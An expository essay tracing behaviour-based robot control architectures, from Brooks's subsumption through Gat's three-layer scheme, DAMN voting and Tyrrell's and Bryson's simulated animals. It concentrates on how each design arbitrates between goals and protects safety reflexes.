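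Toto, a robot from Brooks's laboratory that built maps, is a better answer to Gat's point about memory. It had 12 sonars and a compass, and some of its behaviours recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors. Whenever Toto met a new landmark, an unused behaviour came to represent that place, and links joined the behaviours for neighbouring places. When somebody pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from that place along the links, and the robot used it to find its way. Maja Matarić, who ran the experiments, improved the robot in steps by only adding behaviours, first so that it could recover after getting lost and later so that it could roughly estimate its position. Toto therefore kept a memory without a central store, but its task was to travel between places, and it had no arm to coordinate with its wheels.

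Toto's programming language also borrowed something like Connell's isolation. It grouped processes into behaviours and prevented one behaviour from accessing another's internals, although behaviours could still exchange messages and suppress each other's signals. Brooks's laboratory had evidently found that large networks needed this kind of separation.

Brooks's own list of unsolved problems goes further towards Gat's view. In 1990, a year after Connell's thesis, he asked how to combine "more than a dozen" behaviour-generating modules so that they cooperate productively, although Herbert already had over 40. He also asked how to automate building the connections between modules, which suggests that designing them by hand was becoming a burden.

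*Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* treats fitting many behaviours into a single robot as a separate field of study from making one behaviour work. For one behaviour, Brooks sketches a method of proof. In wall following, for example, the designer requires the readings from three sonars on one side of the robot to stay within set ranges, then tries to show that, from any readings within those ranges, the robot's next action leads to readings that are also within them. The robot needs no estimate of its errors because the designer has allowed for them in advance. Such a proof applies only while that behaviour controls the motors, and Herbert's behaviours take over from one another throughout a trip.

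The cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised a different objection in 1991. He accepted that a surprising amount of activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do, because some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become much simpler with them. Gat treats this as a critique of subsumption as a model of human intelligence, and separates that from the question of whether subsumption is a good way to build robots.

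A robot like Herbert can clear a desk by reacting to can-shaped objects, but its owner may want it to leave alone any can that somebody is still drinking from. Whether a can is in use depends on how full it is, who is nearby and whether they have touched it lately, and no single sensor reading captures all of that. A designer could add a behaviour for each sign, with its own priority. Kirsh's view implies that a robot with some notion of "in use" would need fewer special rules and would cope better with signs the designer had not listed.

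Kirsh's argument does not show that Herbert needed concepts to do the job Connell gave it. But Brooks had no robot that settled the question, and he conceded that nothing built by then came close to what many people hoped for.

### The Roomba

These accounts all predate the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, began selling in 2002, so none of them documents how it arbitrates between its behaviours. Its success is weak evidence for or against a fixed order, though its circumstances would suit one. It has a single task and moves slowly, and a mistake usually leaves nothing worse than a missed patch of carpet. It can also bump gently into furniture without doing harm, so avoiding obstacles and reaching the dirt seldom conflict. Herbert had to reach across somebody's desk, where a small error could knock over a drink.

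## A simulated aircraft that was hard to modify

In 1991 Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported on a layered controller that flew a simulated aircraft from take-off to landing. Their paper, *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture*, criticises the method mainly for making the controller hard to design and change. Gat bases his argument for a capability ceiling largely on their findings.

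An aircraft is a harder test of layered control than a wheeled robot. Allen could always halt, and Herbert could stand still while its arm searched, but an aircraft that stops moving falls. Its safety reflexes have to steer, so they need the same controls as the behaviours that pursue its goals.

Gat quotes the findings without the wiring behind them, so the examples below use a simplified aircraft with three layers:

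- The first layer keeps the aircraft in the air. It levels the wings, and it lowers the nose when the speed drops towards the *stall speed*, below which the wings cannot carry the weight.
- The second holds a chosen altitude by replacing the first layer's nose angle with its own.
- The third takes off, follows a route and lands. It replaces the second layer's target altitude and, near the ground, its nose angle too.

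### Changes that spread upwards

Hartley and Pipitone's main complaint was that subsumption is "not sufficiently modular", and they thought their other problems followed from this one. Upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so the upper layers can't be designed independently and become more and more complex. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller.

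Suppose the first layer of the simplified aircraft has two modules. One chooses a nose angle, and the other moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that raises and lowers the nose. The altitude layer attaches to the wire between them. If the designer later merges the two modules, the first layer may fly just as well on its own, but the altitude layer no longer has a wire to attach to. It fails, and so does the landing layer, which relies on it.

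Most software avoids this by giving each component a declared interface, so that its author can change anything behind that interface. In subsumption, a later layer may tap any wire in an earlier one, so changing any wire could break a later layer.

Something similar happened on a small scale with Allen, where Brooks split the driving module in two and reworked level 2 between the 1985 and 1986 versions. His rule of never altering a finished layer prevents such cascades only if the layer is right the first time and the vehicle stays the same. Making an aircraft heavier raises its stall speed, so the designer has to change the first layer.

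Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, describes the same mechanism more favourably, writing that suppression acts on the channels between behaviours and does not affect their inner workings. This is true of a single module but not of a layer, because the wires between a layer's modules are part of its inner workings. Gat adds that subsumption has no mechanism to enforce layering, or even to support it. It only lets one wire override another, so layering depends on the designer's discipline.

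An earlier study had run into related trouble with far less code. Arnold (1989), in *Experiences with the subsumption architecture*, built a simulation called the Subsumption Architecture Tool, in which a designer could quickly assemble and test models of a system's behaviour. Building and testing it exposed five issues:

- how far each layer commits the system
- redundant code
- how to divide up the problem, and in what programming style
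- the complexity of large systems
- the capacity for abstract reasoning

Arnold illustrates their effects with only two sample layers. Redundancy arises because layers that share no world model may each have to process the same readings. Hartley and Pipitone raised the same concern about the complexity of large systems two years later.

Both studies used simulators, which matters less here than it did for Allen's collision tests. A simulator may make a robot's sensors seem more reliable than they are, but the effort of rewriting a controller is real even in simulation. A bigger weakness is that a single aircraft controller is not enough evidence to tell whether the faults came from the architecture or from one team's design.

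### The same reading in two situations

Brooks dealt with tangled wiring by cutting the connections between modules and letting them communicate through the world, as Herbert's wheels and arm did. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful in only a few cases, because "very similar states of the world could mean different things depending on the context".

When the aircraft is 30 metres above a runway and flying at 35 metres per second, it should climb if it has just taken off and descend if it is about to land. Vertical speed does not reliably distinguish the two cases. If a rising aircraft always kept climbing and a sinking one always landed, a downdraught that pushed a climbing aircraft down for a second would start a landing. The aircraft needs a record that it is taking off, because its current height and speed do not provide one.

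Bryson describes how Herbert's arm blocked the robot's view of a can when reaching for it. Herbert normally kept searching when it saw no can, so the search behaviour would have taken over and prevented the grasp. According to Bryson, Herbert's builders solved this with a timer that let the grasping behaviour switch off the others for a set period. She presents the timer as an addition made for Herbert, but the idea is probably older, since Allen already had timed suppression in 1986.

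The timer is a crude form of memory. While it runs, it keeps the decision to pick up a can in force, even though no module records that decision. Even if somebody takes the can away, the other behaviours remain switched off until the timer runs out.

### When the lower layer should win

Hartley and Pipitone's third finding is that sometimes "the low level should override higher levels". They add that deciding which of two behaviours is the higher one is sometimes "completely artificial".

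Ranking altitude and heading can be artificial, because neither goal is more advanced than the other, yet a stack of layers requires the designer to put one on top. The two goals also interact, because an aircraft turns by banking, or tilting its wings. At a bank of 60 degrees, the wings must produce twice their usual lift to hold altitude, which raises the stall speed by about 40 per cent, for example from 25 to 35 metres per second. A behaviour that controls only the heading can therefore stall an aircraft that the altitude layer was flying safely.

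The stall reflex shows why the direction matters. Suppose the aircraft flies at 35 metres per second, 50 metres below its target altitude, with just enough engine power to overcome drag. The altitude layer raises the nose, and the aircraft trades speed for height. After a climb of about 30 metres, its speed has fallen to 25 metres per second, the stall speed. The first layer commands the nose down, but the aircraft is still 20 metres below its target, so the altitude layer keeps replacing that command. The aircraft stalls and sinks, and as the altitude error grows, the altitude layer commands the nose even higher, although every module is working as its designer intended.

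Of the three findings, this one matters most for a safety reflex. Poor modularity slows the designer down, and a little memory can resolve an ambiguous reading. But if a goal layer can replace the reflex's command, the reflex may have no effect when the goal layer is wrong, which is the situation it was built for. Subsumption makes this easy to do by accident because designers build the reflexes first and later layers usually control earlier ones, so each added layer could override them.

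Giving the reflex permanent top priority does not solve the problem either. Just before touchdown, a pilot raises the nose and lets the aircraft slow almost to its stall speed, so that it settles gently on the runway. A reflex that always lowered the nose at that speed would push the aircraft into the ground. The reflex has to override other behaviours at 200 metres but not at 2 metres, so its trigger must take account of height and of whether the aircraft is landing. Checking whether the aircraft is landing brings back the problem of context.

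The best evidence in Brooks's defence is his robot Allen. Its goal only influenced the avoidance module, and its halt reflex had a separate connection to the wheels. Brooks had therefore built a robot in which a lower layer could stop a higher one five years before Hartley and Pipitone asked for it. Allen shows that subsumption can protect a reflex, but it does not answer Gat's point, because the protection came from where Brooks chose to connect the wires, and the architecture would also have allowed a dangerous connection.

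Bryson reaches a similar conclusion from the later history of several families of agent designs. She argues that an agent in a changing environment needs a parallel monitoring system that can redirect its attention. She allows that this could be a separate system with priority over the main selection of actions, so that an alarm could interrupt whatever the goals had chosen.

### Tooth and Rocky III: advice instead of replacement

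Some robot builders kept the layers but changed how they connect. Gat's examples are two small robots from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which was looking for ways to explore Mars. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars and return for anyone to steer a rover directly, so it has to manage some things for itself. A small robot can support only a small computer, mostly because of the computer's power use (Gat, Desai and colleagues, 1994, *Behavior control for robotic exploration of planetary surfaces*). JPL's robots had 8-bit processors and between 4 and 40 kilobytes of memory.

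Tooth, completed in the summer of 1989, measured 30 by 20 centimetres. It searched for small objects, picked them up in its gripper and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. The task was considerably simplified, since the robot could run only on flat surfaces and its "rocks" had to look and weigh like foam coffee cups covered in black tape, according to KISS Institute for Practical Robotics' *Tooth*.

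Rocky III did a similar job outdoors. KISS Institute for Practical Robotics' *Rocky Micro-Rovers* describes the robot travelling dozens of metres, finding a patch of soft soil, scooping some up, returning to a mock landing craft and putting the sample in a box. It could detect whether it was picking up rock or sand. A JPL news release gives its weight as about 25 kilograms and reports that it crossed boulder-strewn ground in two tests, and a lava field in the Mojave Desert.

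In both robots, Gat writes, the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of suppressing their results. For example, a layer that wants the robot to go north can pass "north" to a steering layer, which heads north as far as the obstacles allow. This deals with two of the aircraft's problems. The lower layer makes the final decision, so a goal cannot cancel a safety response. The upper layer depends only on the lower layer's input, so the designer can rebuild whatever processes that input.

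The contrast with subsumption is less sharp than Gat makes it. On Allen, a goal heading suppressed the wandering heading at the avoidance module's input. Although this replaced one signal with another, it had the effect of advice. Allen used this arrangement in one place, and Tooth and Rocky III made it a general rule. The drawback is that the designer must foresee what advice later layers will need to give and build an input for it.

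Gat reports that the two robots ran "many dozens of trials without failing". If that means 60 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, but this is a far better record than Herbert's. It isn't a fair comparison of architectures, because Herbert had to find cans with a laser on real desks, while Tooth looked for black cups on a flat floor. Gat also helped build both reliable robots. Nobody reports running Tooth with suppression in place of advice, so the simpler task may explain much of the success.

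Giving the robots a different job also meant rewriting their control program, a drawback that advice could not fix.

### The wall that vanished from the sonar

Gat's wider answer depends on how much a robot should remember. A sense-plan-act robot goes wrong when its stored model and plan no longer match the world. A purely reactive robot stores nothing that can go out of date, but it depends entirely on its current sensor readings.

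A smooth wall at a slant to a robot sends back no prompt sonar echo. Carnegie Mellon's *Automatic Learning of Sensor Models for Grid Mapping* describes a mapping method that worked well with sonar in cluttered, rough-walled rooms but "failed dramatically" in smooth-walled areas. A robot without memory may detect a smooth wall at two metres, lose the echo at one metre, treat the way as clear and drive into the wall. Gat's remedy is for the robot to remember that there was a wall a moment ago and conclude that it is probably still there.

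That conclusion is a prediction. Gat (1993) argues in *On the Role of Stored Internal State in the Control of Autonomous Mobile Robots* that stored information causes trouble because of the predictions hidden in it, so a robot should store only what it can predict reliably. "There is a wall here" will still be true in a minute, but "there is a person here" may not be. He also argues that memory should guide a robot's actions, but fresh sensor readings should control them directly.

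### Three layers sorted by memory

The three-layer architecture applies this argument by dividing the software according to how each part relates to time, rather than by competence as subsumption does. The controller keeps no memory, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future. Designers no longer have to decide whether holding an altitude is "higher" than holding a heading, because both belong in the controller.

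As exceptions to the rule, the controller may filter noisy readings, which requires some memory, and may store other things if they expire after a short, fixed time. The expiry limits how long false information can affect the robot, much as Brooks's shorter suppression period limited the damage from a crashed layer.

Gat's main example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot 12 inches (30 centimetres) across with twelve sonars. Its safety code was always running, whatever the other layers were doing. It checked these conditions in order and acted on the first that held:

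1. If the robot had hit something while moving forward, it backed up slowly for a few seconds.
2. If it had hit something while backing up, it stopped for a few seconds.
3. If an obstacle was very close in front, it stopped.
4. If an obstacle was further off, it slowed down.
5. Otherwise it gradually sped up to a maximum.

This fixed priority order ranks only protective actions, so no goal competes in it. The first rule also shows that stopping is not always the safest reflex. Alfred detected collisions from the current in its motors, and by then the drive mechanism was already under strain. If the robot had simply stopped, the motors would have held their position and kept the strain on, so it had to back away.

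A single detection slowed Alfred immediately, but it needed a run of clear readings to return to full speed. Suppose each reading has an independent one-in-four chance of detecting a wall, and the robot needs ten clear readings in a row to regain its speed. The chance of missing the wall all ten times is then about 6 per cent. In practice the misses are not independent, because a robot travelling at a constant slant to a smooth wall can lose the echo every time.

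A simple wall follower steers to keep the reading from its side sonar constant. If it turns too far towards the wall, the echo disappears and the wall seems far away, so the robot turns even further towards it and eventually collides unless the safety code intervenes. The robot Alfred rejected any reading much longer than the last known distance and turned back to the heading it had at the last valid reading. It stopped if it travelled more than two metres without a valid reading. It could therefore pass an ordinary open door, which produces the same long reading as a lost echo, but could travel only two metres on a wrong assumption about where the wall was.

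### What the sequencer added

When an obstacle was directly in front, Alfred's controller did not choose which way to turn, because its readings did not favour left or right. In Gat's scheme, the sequencer makes that choice. While wandering, Alfred turned one way and then the other, increasing the angle until it could move forward a set distance. Increasing the angle requires memory, and Gat warns that a careless version of this behaviour can trap the robot in an endless loop.

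The sequencer also kept track of failed attempts, which Allen and Herbert could not do. At a robot contest in 1993, Alfred had to leave a furnished room through a door that could be in any of three places. It headed for one of the places and tried the next if it had not got out within a time limit.

Alfred came second in that event. In the other, robots had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred was the only one to finish, although it had no sensor for coffeepots and somebody had to tell it when it was near one. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. That short time is relevant evidence because Hartley and Pipitone had complained of having to redesign a whole controller after small changes. But the evidence comes from the robot's own programmer, and the mazes were full of walls, which Alfred followed well.

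Other teams adopted the same division. The best-known version is 3T, which Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (1997) as developed over eight years. Bryson wrote that it was probably the dominant layered architecture for robots at the time, and lists uses including arms for handling hazardous substances and a simulation of an entire space station.

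The versions differ over which layer has control. In 3T, the planner produces plans for the sequencer to carry out. In Gat's own version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer runs the planner and queries it when needed. This matters when a plan goes out of date. A sequencer that only queries the planner can discard a late answer, but one that carries out plans needs some way to detect that a plan no longer fits the situation.

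Gat derived the three layers from the kinds of programs that had worked on robots, and he does not claim that theory requires exactly three. He concedes that the scheme largely ignores sensor processing, world modelling and learning. As with the aircraft, someone designing its controller still has to decide by hand how strongly a goal should pull against an obstacle, or at what height a stall reflex should give way to a landing.

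## An autonomous land vehicle that blended commands instead of replacing them

Tooth and Rocky III protected their safety responses by letting the lower layer make the final decision, but the designer had to build an input for every kind of advice. J. Kenneth Rosenblatt and David Payton, of Hughes Research Laboratories in California, proposed a more general remedy in 1989. They worked on an autonomous land vehicle, which seldom has only one acceptable way to turn in open country. It can pass a boulder on either side, though its route usually makes one side better.

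### What a single command leaves out

Rosenblatt and Payton (1989), in *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture for mobile robot control*, praise subsumption as a powerful way to build a controller from simple behaviours. They see its basic limitation as "the inaccessibility of information internal to a behavior".

An avoidance behaviour rates several turns but sends out only the best one. If another behaviour replaces that command, the ratings of the other turns are lost too, even though one of those turns might have suited both behaviours. Connell had made this kind of isolation between behaviours a rule on Herbert.

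Rosenblatt and Payton's alternative breaks behaviours down into many small units. Tyrrell's *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993) describes the result as a hierarchy with weighted links. A unit near the top might represent avoiding a predator or finding food, and the units at the bottom represent single actions. Each unit passes a positive or negative preference to the units below it. In older hierarchical models of animal behaviour, one unit at each level is selected and suppresses the others. Here every unit stays active, and selection happens only at the bottom, where the action with the highest activation is chosen.

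Rosenblatt and Payton left open how a unit should combine the preferences it receives. Adding them is the obvious choice and is enough to show the scheme's advantages.

### A vote over five turns

Suppose a rock lies straight ahead of a vehicle on a road that bends gently to the right. Two behaviours rate five possible turns from −1 (worst) to 1 (best):

| Turn | Obstacle avoidance | Road following | Sum |
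|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Soft left | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Straight | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Soft right | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hard right | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Under fixed priority with avoidance on top, the vehicle turns hard left, the turn that scores highest for avoidance but is worst for staying on the road. Under voting, it turns soft right, which misses the rock and follows the bend. Compared with the hard left, the soft right scores 0.4 of a point lower for avoidance and 2 points higher for road following.

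Giving road following priority would also produce a soft right here, but only because the road bends. On a straight road, its highest-rated command would steer the vehicle into the rock.

### DAMN on the road

Rosenblatt developed the idea further at Carnegie Mellon University, where he published as Julio Rosenblatt. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1995) describes the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, which steered the university's Navlab vehicles. The vehicles carried cameras, laser range finders and sonars, and different research groups had written the programs that used them.

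Each behaviour gives every candidate turn a vote between −1 and +1. A central program, the arbiter, multiplies each vote by its behaviour's weight, adds up the votes for each turn, smooths the totals and picks the turn with the highest one. Smoothing lets the chosen turn fall between two candidates and keeps the steering from jumping between extremes.

The obstacle avoidance behaviour treats each turn as a curved path. It votes for clear paths and against blocked ones, and its votes against blocked paths are strongest when the collision would come soon. It also votes against near misses, though less strongly than against direct hits.

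Two more safety behaviours guard against tipping over and skidding. On level ground, the sharpest curve a vehicle can take without tipping has a curvature of η*g*/*v*², where *v* is the speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration, and η is the sideways distance from the centre of gravity to the wheels divided by the height of the centre of gravity. If η is 1, the tightest safe curve has a radius of about 10 metres at 10 metres per second and about 41 metres at 20 metres per second. The behaviours vote against any command beyond the limit.

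The remaining behaviours pursue the task:

- ALVINN, a neural network, learned to steer from camera images. Each of its output units already rated one turn, so converting them into votes was easy.
- A goal-seeking behaviour votes for the turn that leads to the next goal point, with its support falling away on either side in a bell curve.
- A route planner rates each turn by how costly it would be to reach the goal from a point further along that path.
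- In remote driving, a human operator marks points on a video image. The system turns them into votes, so the safety behaviours still have a say in where the vehicle goes.

The goal-seeking behaviour can also drop a point that the vehicle cannot reach exactly. It does so once the vehicle enters an ellipse around that point and the next. Allen had no equivalent rule.

Each behaviour votes at its own pace. Rosenblatt gives the example of a reflex that votes ten times a second and a planner that votes once every ten seconds. The arbiter adds up the latest vote from each, so at 5 metres per second the vehicle could travel 50 metres while the same planner vote still counts. Votes need an age limit, like the expiry time on Brooks's wires, or a crashed behaviour could keep influencing the steering.

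Rosenblatt reports that DAMN successfully combined road following, cross-country driving and remote driving with obstacle avoidance. Engineers also used it on outdoor test vehicles at Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, and on indoor robots at Hughes. Rosenblatt's 1997 thesis, *DAMN*, adds driving along routes on a map. *Navigation* describes another project, a vehicle that steered by stereo vision and adopted the same voting over curved paths. These uses are good evidence that separately written programs could share control of a vehicle's steering. They are weaker evidence of safety, because a vehicle can complete a route even if it often comes close to hitting something.

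### How goals can outvote a reflex

Rosenblatt argued that DAMN preserves the function of the safety behaviours as designers add new ones. The sums do not guarantee this.

Suppose the rock and the avoidance votes stay the same, but three goal behaviours replace road following. One might seek the goal point, another hold a compass heading and the third favour driving straight to avoid needless turns. DAMN had behaviours of all three kinds. If each votes 0.7 for straight and 0 for everything else, straight scores −1 + 3 × 0.7 = 1.1, hard left scores 1.0, and the vehicle drives into the rock.

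Straight would have scored −0.3 with one goal behaviour and 0.4 with two. None of the three goal behaviours votes as strongly as avoidance. All three may rest on the same fact, that the goal lies ahead, and if so, the sum counts that fact three times.

In the example, any avoidance weight above 1.05 keeps the vehicle off the rock, because a larger weight lowers the score for going straight and raises the score for turning hard left. But with six such goal behaviours the weight would have to exceed 2.1, so the designer has to revisit it whenever the number of behaviours changes.

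Avoidance can always prevent a blocked turn if it holds more than half of the total weight and rates at least one turn at 1. This is true even if every other behaviour gives the blocked turn its full support and votes −1 on the turn that avoidance rates highest. If avoidance rates its best turn at only 0.6, it needs about 56 per cent of the weight.

Rosenblatt found DAMN "fairly insensitive" to the weights. The vehicle reached its goals without collisions when avoidance and goal seeking were weighted 0.75 to 0.25, and again at 0.9 to 0.1. Both settings give avoidance well over half the weight, so the result is expected from the arithmetic, and neither tests the lower avoidance weights at which trouble starts. Avoidance could also fall that low without anyone changing its own weight, because the arbiter rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If avoidance has a weight of 3 and a single goal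 behaviour has 1, avoidance holds 75 per cent. If the designer adds four more behaviours with a weight of 1 each, it holds 37.5 per cent.

Another remedy is a veto, which removes every turn that avoidance rates at −1 before the arbiter adds up the votes for the rest. This restores a small fixed priority order, and with it the problem of the charging post, where the robot has to drive up to an obstacle. DAMN's speed control works like a veto. Each speed behaviour gives the highest speed that satisfies its constraint, and the arbiter takes the lowest of them, so a single behaviour can slow the vehicle however many others allow a higher speed. DAMN has no comparable safeguard for turns.

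### Why averaging can steer into the obstacle

A simpler way to blend two behaviours is to average their commands. Suppose avoidance commands a turn of 30 degrees to the left to get round the rock, and a goal behaviour commands 30 degrees to the right. The average is 0 degrees, which sends the vehicle straight into the rock, although following either command alone would have avoided it. Adding repulsive forces, as Allen did, has a related weakness when the obstacle is directly ahead.

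Votes avoid this because they include ratings for the turns in between. If the goal behaviour rates the five turns −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, adding the avoidance votes gives 0, 0.1, −1, 1.1 and 1.9. Straight ahead scores lowest, and the vehicle turns hard right. Rosenblatt (1997), in the journal version of *DAMN*, describes the arbiter as choosing "without the need to average commands".

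The protection against averaging depends on the shape of the votes. If two equal bell curves have peaks no more than two standard deviations apart, their sum has a single peak halfway between them, and the arbiter picks the average. That is harmless when two goals favour slightly different turns on open ground, but dangerous when an obstacle stands in the middle and no behaviour votes against hitting it. A behaviour that reports only its favourite turn, spread into a bell curve, gives the arbiter little more information than a single command would.

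### Tyrrell's simulated animal

The vehicle reports don't compare voting with other schemes under the same conditions. Toby Tyrrell made that comparison at the University of Edinburgh, using a simulated animal. The animal had to find food and water, escape two kinds of predator, avoid hazards such as cliffs, keep itself clean, return to its den before dark and reproduce. It could perform only one action at a time, and its senses were unreliable. Tyrrell scored each life by how many times the animal mated before it died.

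He deliberately left out subsumption because he saw it as a way of building controllers. It has no rule for weighing one need against another, so in his view a designer could use it to build any of the mechanisms he tested. His results therefore apply to ways of choosing between behaviours and are not evidence for or against Brooks's wiring.

Tyrrell ran each mechanism about 1,650 times in each of four versions of the world. These are the average scores for four of them:

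| Mechanism | How it chooses an action | Average matings |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt and Payton's network, extended by Tyrrell | Combines the preferences of all needs, then picks the best action | 8.31 |
| Drives | Calculates an urgency for each need and lets the most urgent one choose | 6.23 |
| Konrad Lorenz's model of instinct | Lets each urge build up like water in a tank until the animal acts on it | 2.71 |
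| Pattie Maes's network | Spreads activation between linked actions until it settles on one | 0.25 |

The drives model is the closest of these to fixed priority, since one need takes full control, but the ranking changes from moment to moment. For thirst, Tyrrell multiplied the water shortage by one plus the strength of any water the animal could see or remember, and then by 0.95. With a shortage of 0.5 and a water signal of 0.8, the urgency is 0.86. With no water seen or remembered, it is 0.48. The urgency of reproducing is 0.30 with no mate in sight and 0.92 beside a mate the animal has already courted. Escaping from a close predator scores 0.99. A thirsty animal near water will therefore drink unless it is beside such a mate or a predator is close. Tyrrell set these formulas by hand, whereas the modules of a later simulated house robot learned the values of their bids.

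Tyrrell attributes the network's advantage partly to compromise. A hazard rules out only some directions. When avoiding hazards wins under the drives model, the animal moves directly away from the hazard, even if there is food off to one side. The network can take both the hazard and the food into account and head for the food.

### Why Tyrrell stopped adding up the preferences

Tyrrell's network at first simply summed the preferences for each action, and the animal moved constantly and never ate, drank or mated. Moving can help meet nearly every need, so the move actions collected preferences from all over the network, while an action such as drinking collected them from very few places. The same fault drove the vehicle into the rock, since in both cases an action won by having support from many sources.

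Tyrrell then penalised actions whose reward was distant or uncertain. The penalties were so harsh that a starving animal would not approach food it could clearly see. In the third version he softened them and changed how a unit combines its inputs, so that the strongest preference for an action and the strongest against it counted most and the others added only a little.

The simplest form of this rule counts only the strongest vote for each command and the strongest vote against it. In the rock example with three goal behaviours, straight scores 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and hard left scores 1.0, so the reflex holds, and adding more goal behaviours of the same strength would change nothing. With road following, the scores are 0, 0.1, −0.5, 1.0 and 0.9, and soft right still wins. The rule allows compromise, but a command no longer gains from having more behaviours vote for it. The reflex does not have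 a full veto, because one goal behaviour that voted 1 for straight and −1 for every other turn would bring straight level with hard left at 0.

The winning mechanism thus owed a good deal to Tyrrell's own additions. He tried to treat all the mechanisms fairly, spending about equal time tuning each one and repairing small faults when this left the basic design intact. He still regarded score comparisons as fairly weak evidence. Chance does not explain the gap between the network and the drives model, but the gap varied widely across the four worlds. In the standard world the network scored 8.09 against 6.44. In one variant, where Tyrrell had changed the reliability and costs of the animal's movements, it scored 13.38 against 8.78, and that variant accounts for more than half of the total difference.

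### Bryson's prioritised animal

Joanna Bryson later entered a mechanism of her own in Tyrrell's simulator, and reports the results in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*. Her program, Edmund, applies fixed priority to a list of activities, which it checks afresh on every cycle. The main list ran as follows:

1. Flee, hide or look more closely when there are signs of a predator.
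2. Pursue, court and mate with any mate nearby.
3. Head home if it is late.
4. Look around for danger.
5. By day, use any food, water or other resource that the animal needs and that is available.
6. Move on.
7. Sleep, if at home at night.

Once homing or looking around has run, it is unavailable for at least five cycles so that lower-priority activities can run. Without this exception, an animal that had to look around would never do anything else.

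Bryson used Tyrrell's own code for the extended network and ran both mechanisms over 6,600 times in his four worlds. She then repeated the test with much less food:

| World | Edmund | Extended network | Edmund, scarce food | Extended network, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1: different perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2: poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
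| Variant 3: different movement | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, Edmund did better in three worlds out of four and clearly worse in the fourth. It averaged 8.51 across all four, against 8.31, a difference that Bryson reports as not significant. With scarce food, the averages were 8.32 and 6.08, a significant difference.

These scores are strong evidence against the claim that an agent with many conflicting goals needs all its behaviours to influence every decision. Edmund ignored most of them most of the time and did at least as well. Bryson's explanation is that the bottleneck is finding a good design, which is easier when the program handles less at once. Edmund had 26 thresholds, 20 of which took one of four standard values. The network had 264 weights. Most were 1 or −1, but the other 75 took 37 different values. Bryson wrote Edmund's program in about six working days.

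The scores do not show that priority beats blending when both are tuned equally. Bryson watched the animal in the simulator and fixed what went wrong, much as Tyrrell had. For example, it kept freezing in front of cat-like predators, which then killed it, so she stopped it from freezing when they were near. She then tried random values for six critical thresholds in 4,400 trials and retested the best few sets. This raised the score by 25 per cent, about ten times the final margin in the normal worlds. The network had no comparable search, and Tyrrell had found it impossible to optimise the mechanisms' settings automatically.

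The scarce-food test is more informative because nobody had tuned either animal for it. In the standard world the network's score fell by 41 per cent and Edmund's by 10 per cent, possibly because the network's weights balanced hunger against everything else in a way that suited plentiful food. This weakness was not general, since the network scored well in variant 3 whether or not food was scarce. Edmund mated more often in variant 2 when food was scarce, which suggests that its animal normally spent too long eating.

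Neither comparison measures how well a scheme protects a safety reflex. The score counts matings, so an animal that takes fatal risks can still do well. Bryson's first program did nothing but pursue mates. On average, its animal lived for less than half a day but mated slightly more than twice, about eight times as often as the animal with Maes's network. A vehicle that scored well on this basis could still be unsafe on a road.

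Edmund also relied less on fixed priorities than its list suggests. Its animal often ran into cliffs and other animals while chasing mates. Moving hazards up the order would have interrupted the chase each time, so Bryson changed the routine that picks a direction during the chase so that it blended the mate's position with nearby dangers. The ranking still determined whether the animal pursued a mate.

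## Genghis and OBELIX: learning part of a wired hierarchy

Bryson ranked her simulated animal's activities by hand, and Tyrrell chose his network's weights by hand. In 1990 Brooks wanted to automate the building of both the behaviours and the connections between them. Two experiments from this period each automated one part and left the other to the designer. Genghis, a six-legged robot, had fixed leg behaviours and learned when each should be active. OBELIX, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes, had a fixed order of behaviours and learned what each should do.

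### Eight additions to a walking robot

Brooks wrote Genghis's first walking program entirely by hand. Brooks (1989), in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, describes the robot as 35 centimetres long and about a kilogram in weight. Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to raise and lower it. The program had 57 finite state machines running on four small processors, and 48 of the state machines were a set of eight repeated for each leg.

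Brooks built the program in eight steps. Each step added machines and left the existing ones unchanged:

1. **Standing.** Two machines per leg hold its motors in a set position.
2. **Walking.** The robot lifts its legs in a regular pattern, without using any information about the ground.
3. **Force balancing.** If a leg meets too much resistance as it comes down, it backs off, so a foot that lands on an obstacle tilts the body less.
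4. **Leg lifting.** If a leg hits something while swinging forward, it lifts higher on its next step.
5. **Whiskers.** Two feelers at the front detect an obstacle before the front legs hit it, and those legs then lift higher.
6. **Pitch stabilisation.** When the body tips steeply forwards or backwards, this layer blocks force balancing in the legs that carry the most weight.
7. **Prowling.** The robot walks only for a short time after its infrared sensors detect something moving.
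8. **Steering.** The legs on the side where the movement is take shorter backward strokes, so the robot turns that way.

Walking needs very little central control. One machine adds up the forward swing of all six legs, where a leg pointing straight out counts as zero, and sends every leg a small correction that brings the sum back towards zero. In a raised leg, a reflex suppresses the correction and swings the leg forward. If three raised legs each swing forward by 20 degrees, the sum becomes 60, so the three legs on the ground each move back by 20 degrees, pushing the body forward.

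A second central machine triggers the lifting. One version lifts three legs at once every 1.2 seconds, which gives the *alternating tripod* gait of many insects. The robot always stands on the front and back legs of one side and the middle leg of the other. Another version lifts one leg every 0.4 seconds.

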